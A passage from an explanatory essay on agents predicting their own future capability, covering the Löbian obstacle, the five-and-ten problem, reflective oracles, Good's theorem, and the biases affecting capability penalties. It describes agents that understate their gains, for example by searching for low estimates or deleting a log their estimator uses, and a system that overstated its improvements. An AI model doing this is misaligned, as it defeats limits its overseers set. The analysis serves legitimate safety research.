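*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that makes the failure precise. An endless series of theories can be consistent even if each one includes the standard axioms of arithmetic and proves that the next is sound. But such theories have only nonstandard models, which means they are true only of structures that contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. Roughly speaking, the agents can prove that someone presses the button on some day, but the number of that day is one of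 the extra ones, so counting up from 0 never reaches it.

Demski and Garrabrant describe the task as avoiding two failures. An agent that trusts its later self because it trusts the output of its own reasoning is inconsistent, while one that trusts its later self without a reason can be consistent but still put things off forever. An agent could likewise keep postponing the measurement of its own gains if it trusted each upgrade to do it properly later.

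### The Gödel machine's demand for proof

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a self-modifying agent called the Gödel machine. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, its code, its environment and the rewards it is meant to collect. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after it has proved that making the change now has a higher expected reward than continuing to search.

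Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is better than leaving the code as it is and continuing to search. The proof has to account for any better rewrite that the search might find later. Schmidhuber therefore argued that each change the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms, and not a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

The machine must ignore every improvement whose benefit it can't prove, however large. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements about such a machine can't be proved in its system. The Löbian obstacle adds a difficulty when the value of a rewrite depends on what the new version will later prove and act on. The guarantee also depends on the axioms, and if they describe the environment wrongly, the machine can prove that a harmful change is beneficial.

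### A prediction that makes itself wrong

Even an agent with enough memory, time and knowledge can fail to predict itself, because the prediction may change what it does. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a mapmaker who draws a road that is still being built. If the builders see the map and are determined to prove it wrong, the mapmaker cannot draw the road accurately.

A limit on capability gain can produce the same effect. Suppose an agent's ability rises by 5 if it takes an upgrade and by 0 if it declines. The agent predicts its gain and takes the upgrade only if the prediction is below 3.

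| Predicted gain | What the agent does | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | Takes the upgrade | 5 |
| 3 or more | Declines | 0 |

No definite prediction is correct. If the agent first predicts 0, it will take the upgrade, so it revises the prediction to 5. But then it will decline the upgrade, so it revises the prediction back to 0, and the cycle repeats endlessly.

The agent can avoid this problem by choosing at random. If it takes the upgrade with probability p, its expected gain is 5p, which equals 3 when p = 0.6. A prediction of 3 is then correct on average, although the gain each time is either 5 or 0. This requires a small change to the original rule, which has the agent decline at exactly 3, so that the agent can choose at random in that case.

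A gradual rule also works. Suppose the agent always takes the upgrade when the predicted gain, g, is at most 2, never takes it when g is 4 or more, and in between takes it with probability (4 − g)/2. The prediction is correct when g = 5(4 − g)/2, which gives g = 20/7, or about 2.9. The agent then takes the upgrade about 57% of the time. Designers who meant to keep gains below 3 would probably not want either solution, since both let the agent gain 5 more than half the time.

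A simpler reply is that the agent should ask how much its ability would rise if it took the upgrade, not how much it will rise. The answer is 5 whatever the agent goes on to do, so the agent declines and the loop disappears. The formulas for attainable utility preservation already work this way, because they compare the value of acting with the value of doing nothing. The loop affects only penalties that use an unconditional forecast of the agent's own future.

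### The trouble with "if I take it"

Conditional predictions bring a problem of their own once an agent knows what it is going to do. The usual formula for the probability of B given A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If the agent is certain that it will decline the upgrade, the probability of taking it is 0, and the formula gives 0/0. The agent's estimate of what it would gain from the upgrade is therefore undefined.

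Standard logic does not help an agent estimate what it would gain from an upgrade it will decline, because any "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. Both "if I take the upgrade, I gain 5" and "if I take the upgrade, I gain 1,000" are therefore true.

The five-and-ten problem shows how this can lead an agent to a bad choice. An agent may take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it wants as much money as possible. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant show that with a long enough search, this agent always takes the $5:

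1. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".
2. If the agent finds a proof of P, its rule makes it take the $5.
3. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
4. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove this about itself.
5. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove P. It finds the proof and takes the $5.

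More thought doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent's own choice makes the statement true. An agent that searched for proofs of what each choice brings, shortest first, and accepted the first one it found would take the $10 in this simple case. But a misleading proof can also be short, and it barely gets longer when the world becomes harder to analyse, whereas the proof that leads to the right choice does get longer.

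In the upgrade example, only overestimates persist. An agent that wrongly concludes that the upgrade would bring a gain of 1,000 will decline it and never discover the error. If it wrongly concludes that the gain would be 0, it will take the upgrade and gain 5, which exposes the error only after the agent has exceeded its limit.

An agent that is slightly uncertain about its own behaviour can avoid dividing by a probability of zero when it estimates the result of an unlikely action, but the estimate may not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that always takes the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. When it considers going right, it imagines being damaged, so it expects a bad result. Similarly, an agent that would take an upgrade only after a fault would estimate how much the upgrade would help a faulty version of itself.

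Another remedy is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it can't foresee, so that it can learn from what happens. This suits choices that come up often and do little harm. It suits a capability penalty poorly, because the agent would sometimes have to take the upgrades the penalty is meant to discourage, and a permanent upgrade can't be repeated from the same starting point. The agent can also draw the wrong lesson from the results. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a security guard works for an employer who can read the guard's character. The guard might go unpunished for a single unpredictable theft but would lose the job over a settled habit of stealing.

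### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano showed that consistent self-prediction is possible in principle. Their construction uses an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle. Oracles usually come in a hierarchy, in which each can answer questions only about machines that use weaker oracles. Theirs, called a reflective oracle, can answer questions about machines that use it.

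A machine can ask it whether some machine M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. For machines that always finish, the rule is:

- if the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes
- if the probability is less than p, the oracle answers no
- if the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random

Allowing a random answer in the last case removes the paradoxes. A machine might ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. A definite yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is when the rule permits a random answer. *Reflective Oracles* proves that there is an oracle that handles all such questions at once.

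The upgrade example has the same structure. Suppose the agent asks the oracle whether the agent will take the upgrade with a probability above 0.6, and takes it only if the answer is no. The oracle can be consistent only if it answers no 60% of the time.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles to build an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. They also show that the required oracle is limit-computable. This means a program can produce approximations that approach the right answers, but nobody can tell at any stage how close they are, so a gain in capability estimated this way would have an error of unknown size.

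Reflective oracles also leave out the limits that make the problem hard for real agents. Demski and Garrabrant note that agents built on them need unlimited processing power and know all the consequences of their beliefs. A weak agent with such an oracle can look up how a much stronger one will probably act, while a real agent has to estimate this with less computing power than the stronger one uses.

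### Agents that learn to predict themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop the idea into a theory of agents that learn what they themselves are like. Such an agent has hypotheses about whole universes, each of which includes the agent as well as its surroundings. It predicts its own next action by averaging over these hypotheses:

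probability of action a = Σ (weight of the universe) × (probability of a in that universe)

After every action and observation, the agent gives more weight to the possible universes in which that event was more likely. Suppose it starts with two equally likely universes, one where it takes 90% of the upgrades it is offered and one where it takes 10%. At first, it puts the chance of taking the next upgrade at 50%. If it then sees itself take one, the weight of the first universe rises to 0.9, and the predicted chance of taking another becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

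To predict itself well, an agent must give some weight to the universe it actually inhabits, which Meulemans and his co-authors call a grain of truth. Its predictions then converge to the correct probabilities, even while the agent is still changing. It must also give every possible history a probability above zero, which they call a grain of uncertainty. This keeps conditional predictions from being undefined (0/0), but it doesn't ensure that their values are sensible.

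The theory includes a simple form of anticipated improvement. An agent that looks one step ahead acts a little better than its self-model first predicts. As the self-model learns this pattern, its predictions begin to include one step of planning, so looking one step beyond them amounts to planning two steps ahead. This process can repeat.

Self-prediction can be useful in practice. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms makes it misbehave. An agent like AIXI that only plans its actions would keep entering those rooms, intending to behave properly each time. A self-predicting agent can learn that it doesn't do what it intends in those rooms.

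The same caution can hold an agent back. In another of Wyeth's examples, an agent that is an excellent swimmer wants to reach a nearby island. Once in the water, it could choose to sink, and it isn't sure that it would choose to swim. So it never jumps in and never learns that it would have swum. Wyeth proposed a theorem that such an agent would be nearly optimal if it trusted its own future choices enough, but later marked the proof as broken.

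Meulemans and colleagues prove that this kind of trap can arise in any environment and for any fixed way of behaving. Some set of beliefs will make that behaviour look best, because the agent expects disaster if it does anything else and so never tests the expectation. They also prove that an agent planning a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to reach the behaviour that is best according to its own beliefs, even when those beliefs include a grain of truth. Deliberate exploration can break such a trap, but it may also disable the agent.

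No computer can exactly run these ideal agents or some of the machines in their hypotheses. The theory also assumes that all the agents in a universe use the same oracle, so their predictions of one another agree from the start. It does not explain how an agent could safely change its own decision procedure. A practical approximation would probably give no weight to the universe it is in, and Meulemans and colleagues do not know how quickly its predictions would then get worse.

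## Predicting how well a later self will do

An agent may still forecast how well a more capable version of itself will perform, even if it cannot work out what that version will do. A capability penalty requires only the performance forecast. The term Vingean reflection comes from a 2015 report by Fallenstein and Soares, *Vingean Reflection*.

The same problem comes up whenever an agent decides to keep thinking. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess program considering another minute of thought on a move. The program can't know in advance what it will think, but it wouldn't take the minute if it expected to spend it trying to lose.

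Standard Bayesian decision theory cannot describe this kind of partial foresight, because it assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if such an agent knows its later self will act rationally, it can predict exactly what that self will do. They add that the formal results on Vingean reflection so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough score rather than the best one.

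### Predicting results without predicting moves

Chess ratings show how far a forecast of results can go without a forecast of choices. The Elo system gives each player a number based on past games. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, sets out the formula it uses:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

In the Elo rating system, a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. For a player rated 400 points above the opponent, the formula gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. The weaker player can calculate this without being able to predict the stronger player's moves. Likewise, an agent that expects an upgrade to add 400 points to its rating can predict that its expected score against opponents at its present level will rise from 0.5 to about 0.91, a gain of about 0.41.

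The formula is roughly right in practice. In *The Elo rating system*, the statistician Jeff Sonas (2011) compared it with 1.54 million games. In the 836 games with a rating gap of exactly 400 points, the higher-rated players scored 88.2%. He found that ratings were spread too widely, so a 400-point gap reflected a true difference of about 333. In March 2024 FIDE, the international chess federation, compressed its ratings so that results would match its tables again.

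A rating summarises games a player has already played, so an agent has no rating for a version of itself that has never run. It may still know what that version will try to achieve. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not predict its moves, but they knew that it searched for moves that led to a win.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, shows why this knowledge matters. Suppose an observer gives a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and an imaginary program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The observer has the same forecast for each program's next move but expects to do much better against RandomBlue. When a move looked unlikely, Deep Blue has probably made it because it found something the observer missed, while RandomBlue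 has probably blundered.

An agent could make a similar mistake when estimating a capability gain. If it guessed each choice of its upgraded self and then simulated the outcome of those guesses, it would be measuring the performance of something like RandomBlue. Its estimate would usually be too low, because the guesses leave out the better choices that the present agent can't find.

An agent's choices can also be hard to predict even when it isn't more capable. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes an agent that is less competent overall than people but surprises them because it searches among options they find hard to handle. But in a simple game such as noughts and crosses, a player may already know perfect play, so a more intelligent opponent has no better moves to find.

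### Expecting to learn without knowing what

Suppose one of two conveyors at the parcel depot is faulty. The parcel-sorting agent must switch one off, and it scores 1 if it picks the faulty one and 0 otherwise. It has no idea which one is faulty, so it gives the left conveyor a probability of 0.5. It expects that after a day of study it will be 90% sure which one is faulty, and right 90% of the time.

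The agent is equally likely to end up with a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 for the left conveyor, so

expected later belief = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

| | Now | Expected after study |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the left conveyor is faulty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of picking the faulty conveyor | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The agent expects its belief about the left conveyor to be the same, on average, after studying as before. If it expected an average of 0.7, it would already have reason to believe 0.7. Its expected accuracy still rises, because it will pick whichever conveyor the study indicates. It can therefore predict a gain of 0.4 in accuracy, and a penalty of 0.4λ, without knowing which conveyor it will switch off.

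The estimate depends on the 90% figure. If a day of study really made the agent right only 70% of the time, the gain would be 0.2. Studying also raises the score only if the answer affects what the agent does. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, treats the practical value of evidence separately from its value for forming accurate beliefs. If a mechanic were going to replace both conveyors anyway, studying would still make the agent more accurate but would not change its score.

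### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a general form of this result. An agent can choose an act now or make a free observation first. Write P(e) for the probability of each possible observation e, and U(a, e) for the expected score of act a if the agent observes e. Then:

value of deciding now = the largest value, over all acts a, of Σ P(e) × U(a, e)

value of deciding later = Σ P(e) × (the largest U(a, e) over all acts a)

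An agent that waits for an observation can pick the best act for each possible result, instead of choosing one act for all of them now. It therefore never expects to do worse by waiting, and it expects to do better if there is some chance that the observation will change its decision. The mathematician Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the proof in unpublished notes from the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another early version in a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

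The proof depends on several assumptions, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms makes explicit in *The Value of Knowledge*. One is that the observation doesn't ruin what it is meant to check. Skyrms's counterexample is a film comedy in which Costello assures Abbott that a match is dry because he lit it earlier to make sure. The agent must also be certain that it will learn correctly from the observation and then choose the best act. A compulsive loser who learns correctly but then picks the worst option has no reason to value information. Wyeth's swimmer had a similar doubt about its later self, and never jumped in because it wasn't sure it would choose to swim.

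The theorem can also fail under other theories of rational choice. Under evidential decision theory, the value of an act depends partly on what the act is a sign of. In a variation on Newcomb's problem, an experimenter puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she predicts that the player will take that box alone and leave a second box with a visible $1,000. Her predictions are fairly reliable, even for players who look inside the closed box first. According to Skyrms, a follower of evidential decision theory would refuse a free look. After looking, the player would take both boxes whatever was inside, and taking both is a sign that the closed box is empty.

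*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under existing decision theories, the theorem also fails for agents whose beliefs or desires are too vague to express as exact numbers. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem may be false more generally. In their view, agents should make their actions depend on the answer to a question, and finding out the answer first is rational only when it is a way to do that.

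For a more capable later self, the most useful extension covers agents that learn by thinking and observe nothing new. Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds if, for any statement q,

P(q, given that my later probability for q is x) = x

An agent that meets this condition trusts its later beliefs. If it learned that it would be 80% sure of something tomorrow, it would be 80% sure today. The proof doesn't depend on what causes the beliefs to change, so it could cover an hour of reflection or an upgrade to the agent's reasoning. But it does assume that the agent trusts its later beliefs, which might be a mistake if the upgrade is badly designed.

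### Trust in later conclusions

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that comes to trust its later beliefs, at least approximately. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs will output, and revises them as it proves more theorems. Each probability serves as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. A reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no trader using a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits at its prices while risking only a limited amount of money.

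Garrabrant and his co-authors found an algorithm that meets this standard, and proved that any logical inductor has two properties that bear on self-prediction. Roughly stated, for a statement φ:

- the probability of φ now ≈ the expected later probability of φ
- the probability of φ now, given that its later probability will be above p, is at least about p

The first property rules out predictable changes in a logical inductor's probabilities. The second, self-trust, means that a logical inductor that gives φ a low probability today would raise it to about 95% or more if given the information that its later probability for φ will be more than 95%.

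For example, if there is no quick way to guess a distant digit of π, a logical inductor learns to put the probability that it is a 7 at about 10%. It can expect that once it has calculated the digit, this probability will be either 0 or 1, with an average of 0.1. It can also predict that calculating the digit would raise its chance of naming it correctly from 0.1 to 1, just as the agent could predict that arithmetic would let it open the safe.

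Self-trust avoids the Löbian obstacle because it requires probabilities, not proofs. It also has a sensible exception for paradoxical statements, such as "my later probability for this statement will be below 0.5". This statement is false if the later probability is 0.5 or more, so a logical inductor that learned the later probability was that high would give the statement a probability near 0, despite its later self's higher probability. The theorem allows for this by replacing the sharp cut-off at p with a gradual one.

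These results are far from a practical estimator. They hold only in the long run, over infinite series of statements, so they don't guarantee a good estimate for any particular upgrade. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known bounds on how long convergence takes are poor, that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, and that it does not decide what to think about. The self-trust theorem also does not cover a successor with a different design, since it applies to the same reasoner at a later date.

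### What further thinking is worth

An agent with limited time has to decide which computations are worth doing. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of this choice, called rational metareasoning, in the late 1980s and early 1990s. *Learning to select computations* (2017) presents their definition of a computation's value as the expected improvement in the agent's decision from performing it and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

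*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) treats thinking as a decision problem of its own, in which each move is either another calculation or a decision to stop. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best sequence of calculations is usually too hard. Researchers therefore often use a one-step estimate, which values each calculation as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards.

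A one-step estimate can miss a gain entirely. Suppose an agent can take a sure payment of 0.6 or an alternative that pays 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. Before choosing, the agent can run calculations that each give an independent signal about the alternative and are each right 70% of the time. Without any signals, the agent takes the sure payment.

After one favourable signal, the probability that the alternative pays is

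(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5

This is still below 0.6, so the agent would take the sure payment whatever the signal was. The one-step value is therefore 0.

After two favourable signals, the probability is

(0.3 × 0.7²) / (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²) = 0.147 / 0.21 = 0.7

After two favourable signals, the agent takes the alternative and expects 0.1 more than the sure payment. This happens with probability 0.21, so the pair of signals is worth 0.21 × 0.1 = 0.021.

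| Free signals | Probability of taking the alternative | Expected score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.621 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.630 | 0.030 |
| Perfect information | 0.30 | 0.720 | 0.120 |

The agent needs the second signal only when the first is favourable, which happens 42% of the time, so it obtains 1.42 signals on average. If each signal reduces the agent's payoff by some fixed amount, the plan is worth following when that amount is less than 0.021/1.42, or about 0.015. A one-step estimator would never obtain the first signal, and so would never follow the plan.

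Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule never tells an agent to continue calculating when the best possible rule would have it stop. But the one-step rule often stops the agent too early, because it can take several calculations to change the agent's choice. In a test with 25 options, an agent using the one-step rule soon reached a point where no single calculation could change its choice. A rule that accounted for any number of calculations about one option at a time did much better.

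A capability penalty that used one-step estimates would therefore tend to be too small for improvements that help only in combination. In the example, the penalty for the first signal would be zero. If that signal was favourable, the estimated gain from the second would be 0.05, so the penalty would start only at the second signal.

Perfect information would raise the expected score from 0.6 to 0.72, so thinking about these two options can raise it by at most 0.12. Hay and his co-authors use this upper limit to bound how long an agent should think. If each calculation subtracts 0.01 from the score, an agent following the best rule performs at most 0.12/0.01 = 12 calculations on average.

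The boundary between thinking and acting is less clear for current AI agents. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies Russell and Wefald's comparison of benefits and costs to agents that operate computer interfaces. Such an agent may have to act in its environment to get an observation, and a tool it calls for information may also take actions. A penalty on such an agent's gains would have to cover both what it learns from these steps and what it changes by taking them.

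### Where extrapolation fails

Forecasts of performance are least reliable when the later self faces conditions unlike those in its record. Chess ratings work because players keep playing the same game, and a high rating is little evidence of how well someone would run a depot. Even within chess, a pattern can fail to hold outside the range of data it came from. In 2002 Sonas studied only the strongest players and concluded that expected scores rise in a straight line with the rating gap. When he later included weaker players, he found that the relationship was curved.

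Rating rules can also hide large gains. FIDE's table gives a player rated 400 points above an opponent an expected score of 92%, and at the time of Sonas's study FIDE treated every larger gap as if it were 400 points. Yet players with an advantage of 700 to 900 points were scoring between 98% and 100%. An agent that estimated its gains with such a rule would count no benefit from extending its lead beyond 400 points, although it would lose far fewer games.

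Demski and Garrabrant describe the more general danger that a measure may track what matters in ordinary cases but stop doing so in extreme ones, often with little warning. An agent that has become slightly faster many times may have a good record of what small speed increases are worth, but that record may be a poor guide to the value of an upgrade that lets it do an entirely new kind of work.

Tools are also hard to value when some of their uses are undiscovered. The unlabelled machine in an earlier example was easy to value because the agent knew its one possible use and the odds. The agent might list a dozen uses for a general-purpose computer and estimate the value of each, but the total would leave out any uses nobody has thought of yet.

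Good's theorem and the theory of metareasoning both assume that the agent can list its options and the possible outcomes. In the example with the sure payment, perfect information was worth at most 0.12, but the agent would gain 0.4 if, while thinking, it discovered a third option that pays 1 for certain. Discovering an option can't make the agent worse off if it chooses well, because it can ignore the option. The agent may also discover a hazard, which can lower the score it expects.

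Economists and philosophers study such discoveries under the name *growing awareness*. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, under which an agent that discovers a new possibility keeps the relative probabilities of the old ones. For example, an agent might assign a probability of 0.6 to a machine being a sorter and 0.4 to it being a packer, then realise that it might be a printer. If the agent gives the printer a probability of 0.5, it lowers the others to 0.3 and 0.2, keeping their ratio at 3 to 2.

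This rule helps only after the discovery, and it doesn't determine how likely the new possibility is. The old ratio may also need to change. For example, if the agent thought of a printer because it noticed an ink stain, and packers also use ink to stamp boxes, the stain makes a packer more likely relative to a sorter.

An agent can sometimes estimate how often it will be surprised without knowing what the surprises will be. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, building on an idea from Alan Turing. The probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If an agent has examined 50 tools, each with one main use, and five uses came up only once, the chance that the next tool has a new use is about 5/50, or 10%. The method assumes that the next tool comes from the same source as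 the earlier ones, and it doesn't estimate how much a new use would add to the agent's ability.

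## How choosing among noisy estimates understates gains

An agent can understate its gains even if its estimates are right on average and it has no reason to prefer a wrong answer. An agent that is penalised for its estimated gains favours actions with low estimates. An estimate may be low because the gain is small or because the error happens to be negative, so the agent tends to choose actions whose gains it has underestimated.

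Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, described the same effect for people who choose the option with the highest estimated value. In their example, three options are each worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler put the expected disappointment at 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and at 0.07 when they are 3 apart, replacing their original figures of 0.22 and 0.00.

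### Ten actions with equal task reward

Suppose an agent can take any of ten actions that earn the same task reward. The true gain in capability from each action varies around a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 1. The agent estimates each gain with an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1. Both the gains and the errors are normally distributed. The agent picks the action with the lowest estimated gain.

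The two sources of variation combine, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or about 1.41. The lowest of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean:

average lowest estimate = 5 − 1.54 × 1.41 ≈ 2.8

This is about 2.2 below the mean. True gains and errors vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the difference:

average true gain of the chosen action = 5 − 2.2/2 ≈ 3.9

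The penalty is therefore about 1.1λ too small. It still helps, because an action picked at random would have an average gain of 5.

The bias grows as the agent searches more actions. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average highest value among n standard normal draws, which by symmetry also gives the lowest:

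m ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

For the agent in the example, this gives the following rounded figures:

| Actions searched | Average lowest estimate | Average true gain | Understatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.82 | 3.91 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1.46 | 3.23 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 2.71 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.88 | 1.56 | 3.44 |

With a million actions to choose from, the agent usually finds one that appears to reduce its capability. A penalty that applies only to increases would then be zero, although the action's true gain averages 1.56.

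If true gains have a standard deviation of τ and errors have one of σ, the general formula is

understatement = m × σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

Doubling the errors in the ten-action case lowers the average estimated gain from the chosen action to 1.6 and raises its average true gain to 4.3. With a noisier estimator, the agent therefore gains more but receives a smaller penalty.

### When the error changes what the agent does

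The bias can make an agent act when it should do nothing. Suppose each of the ten actions earns 3.5 points, λ is 1, and doing nothing scores 0. If the lowest estimate is 2.8, that action appears to score 0.7, so the agent takes it. But its expected true gain is 3.9, so its expected score is −0.4.

When some estimates are noisier than others, the agent also tends to pick actions it understands poorly. Suppose it knows that one familiar action has a gain of 4, while nine unfamiliar ones each have a true gain of 5 and an estimation error with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent picks the action with the lowest estimated gain, it picks an unfamiliar one 79% of the time, because at least one of the nine estimates usually falls below 4. The estimate for an upgrade unlike any before it is likely to be particularly uncertain.

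In some designs the bias is reversed. Suppose the parcel-sorting agent uses a single forecast, x, of how many parcels it would sort with the conveyors, both to plan and to compute the penalty. The conveyor plan then scores

x − λ(x − 10) = (1 − λ)x + 10λ

When λ is below 1, an overestimate raises the score, so the agent tends to choose plans whose gains it has overestimated. At λ = 1 the error cancels out, and above 1 the agent again favours plans whose gains it has underestimated. Errors in the estimates for auxiliary goals aren't offset in this way, because those estimates affect only the penalty.

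### Goodhart's law

The optimizer's curse is one form of Goodhart's law, which is that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. In a capability penalty, the pattern is the link between estimated and true gains, and the agent tends to weaken it by searching for low estimates.

Demski and Garrabrant describe four ways this can happen. Regressional Goodhart is the optimizer's curse. In their example, a basketball coach who picks players by height alone gets a team that plays worse than its height would suggest, because height and skill are only partly related. Extremal Goodhart is the breakdown in extreme cases described in the previous section, and a longer search is more likely to reach such cases. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what it normally tracks, like a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain.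 An agent might likewise delete a log that its estimator uses, lowering the estimate without changing its ability. Adversarial Goodhart involves deliberate manipulation, which a later section covers.

### Shrinking each estimate towards the mean

Smith and Winkler proposed correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what the decision-maker already believed. With normal gains and errors, the correction is

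corrected estimate = prior mean + b × (estimate − prior mean), where b = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

In the ten-action case b is 1/2, so the agent moves each estimate halfway towards 5. The lowest estimate goes from an average of 2.8 to 3.9, which matches the average true gain of the action it belongs to, so the bias disappears. The correction works for any number of actions. It doesn't change which action has the lowest estimate here, because all the errors have the same spread. When some estimates are noisier than others, the correction moves the noisier ones further towards the mean and can change the agent's choice.

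All this depends on the prior. If the agent wrongly believes that gains average 3, its corrected estimate for the chosen action averages 2.9, which is still 1 too low. Shrinking towards 0 gives 1.4, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected estimate. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that shrinkage is optimal with the right prior and performs worse when the prior's mean is wrong.

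An agent that has a record of similar changes can use it to estimate the prior. *SAGE* (2026) does this for an AI system that repeatedly rewrites prompts and keeps the versions that test best. Multiplying the measured improvements gave a total gain of 29.4%, which *SAGE* describes as too optimistic because the system had selected the best results. From the test results, *SAGE* estimates that true improvements averaged about 1%, with a standard deviation of 1.9%. The measurement errors were larger than this standard deviation, so the correction moved the measured improvements more than halfway towards the average. The system overstated its gains because it selected for large ones, and if large gains were penalized, the same noise would lead it to understate them.

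There may be no such record for an unprecedented upgrade. Demski and Garrabrant also doubt that any prior can account for problems with proposals that someone has optimised to score well under that prior.

Another remedy is to estimate the chosen action again with new data. If the new error is independent of the first, the second estimate averages 3.9 in the ten-action case, which is correct. But a new estimate does not remove errors that both estimators share. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated matching refugees to cities in a setting where no method could beat random assignment. Standard methods that used a predictive model still estimated employment gains of about 60%. They also prove that using separate data for choosing and evaluating may not help, even when the model is accurate on past data.

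One cause is regularisation, a standard technique that pulls a model's estimates towards zero where it has little data. This is harmful under a capability penalty, because unfamiliar upgrades would appear to bring small gains. Two estimators trained this way could produce the same low figure.

### Charging an upper bound

Designers could instead penalize the largest gain that is reasonably likely. In the ten-action case, adding 1.645 to an estimate gives an upper bound that should be too low only 5% of the time. But the bound for the action the agent chooses is too low about 25% of the time, because the agent has searched for an unusually low estimate. With 1,000 actions, it is too low about 80% of the time.

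A wider margin can cover every action at once. For ten actions, adding about 2.6 to each estimate gives upper bounds with at most a 5% chance that any of them is too low. The bound counted against the chosen action then averages 5.4, while its true gain averages 3.9, so the agent will turn down some useful work. For 1,000 actions, the margin must be about 3.9.

Upper bounds discourage the agent from choosing an action merely because its estimate is uncertain. But the designers must know how large the errors can be, and this is hardest to know for upgrades that no one has tried. Overman and Bayati's method of raising λ after failures avoids this requirement, but only if someone can observe the failures.

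### Picking at random among good actions

Quantilization limits how hard an agent searches. Jessica Taylor proposed it while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the agent starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from, say, the best 10%. The expected harm is then at most 10 times what it would be if it picked from the whole distribution.

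The same reasoning gives a limit on the bias in a penalty. If the understatement averages at most c over the trusted distribution, it averages at most c/f for an agent that picks from the best fraction f. In the running example, c is about 0.4, counting overestimates as zero, so the limit for the best 10% is 4. The actual understatement is only about 1.2, whether the agent searches 1,000 actions or a million.

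But a quantilizing agent passes over actions whose gains really are small. With a million actions, the one with the lowest estimate has an average true gain of about 1.6, compared with 3.8 for a random pick from the 10% with the lowest estimates. Quantilization makes the charge more accurate here, but the agent becomes more capable than it would by choosing the action with the lowest estimate.

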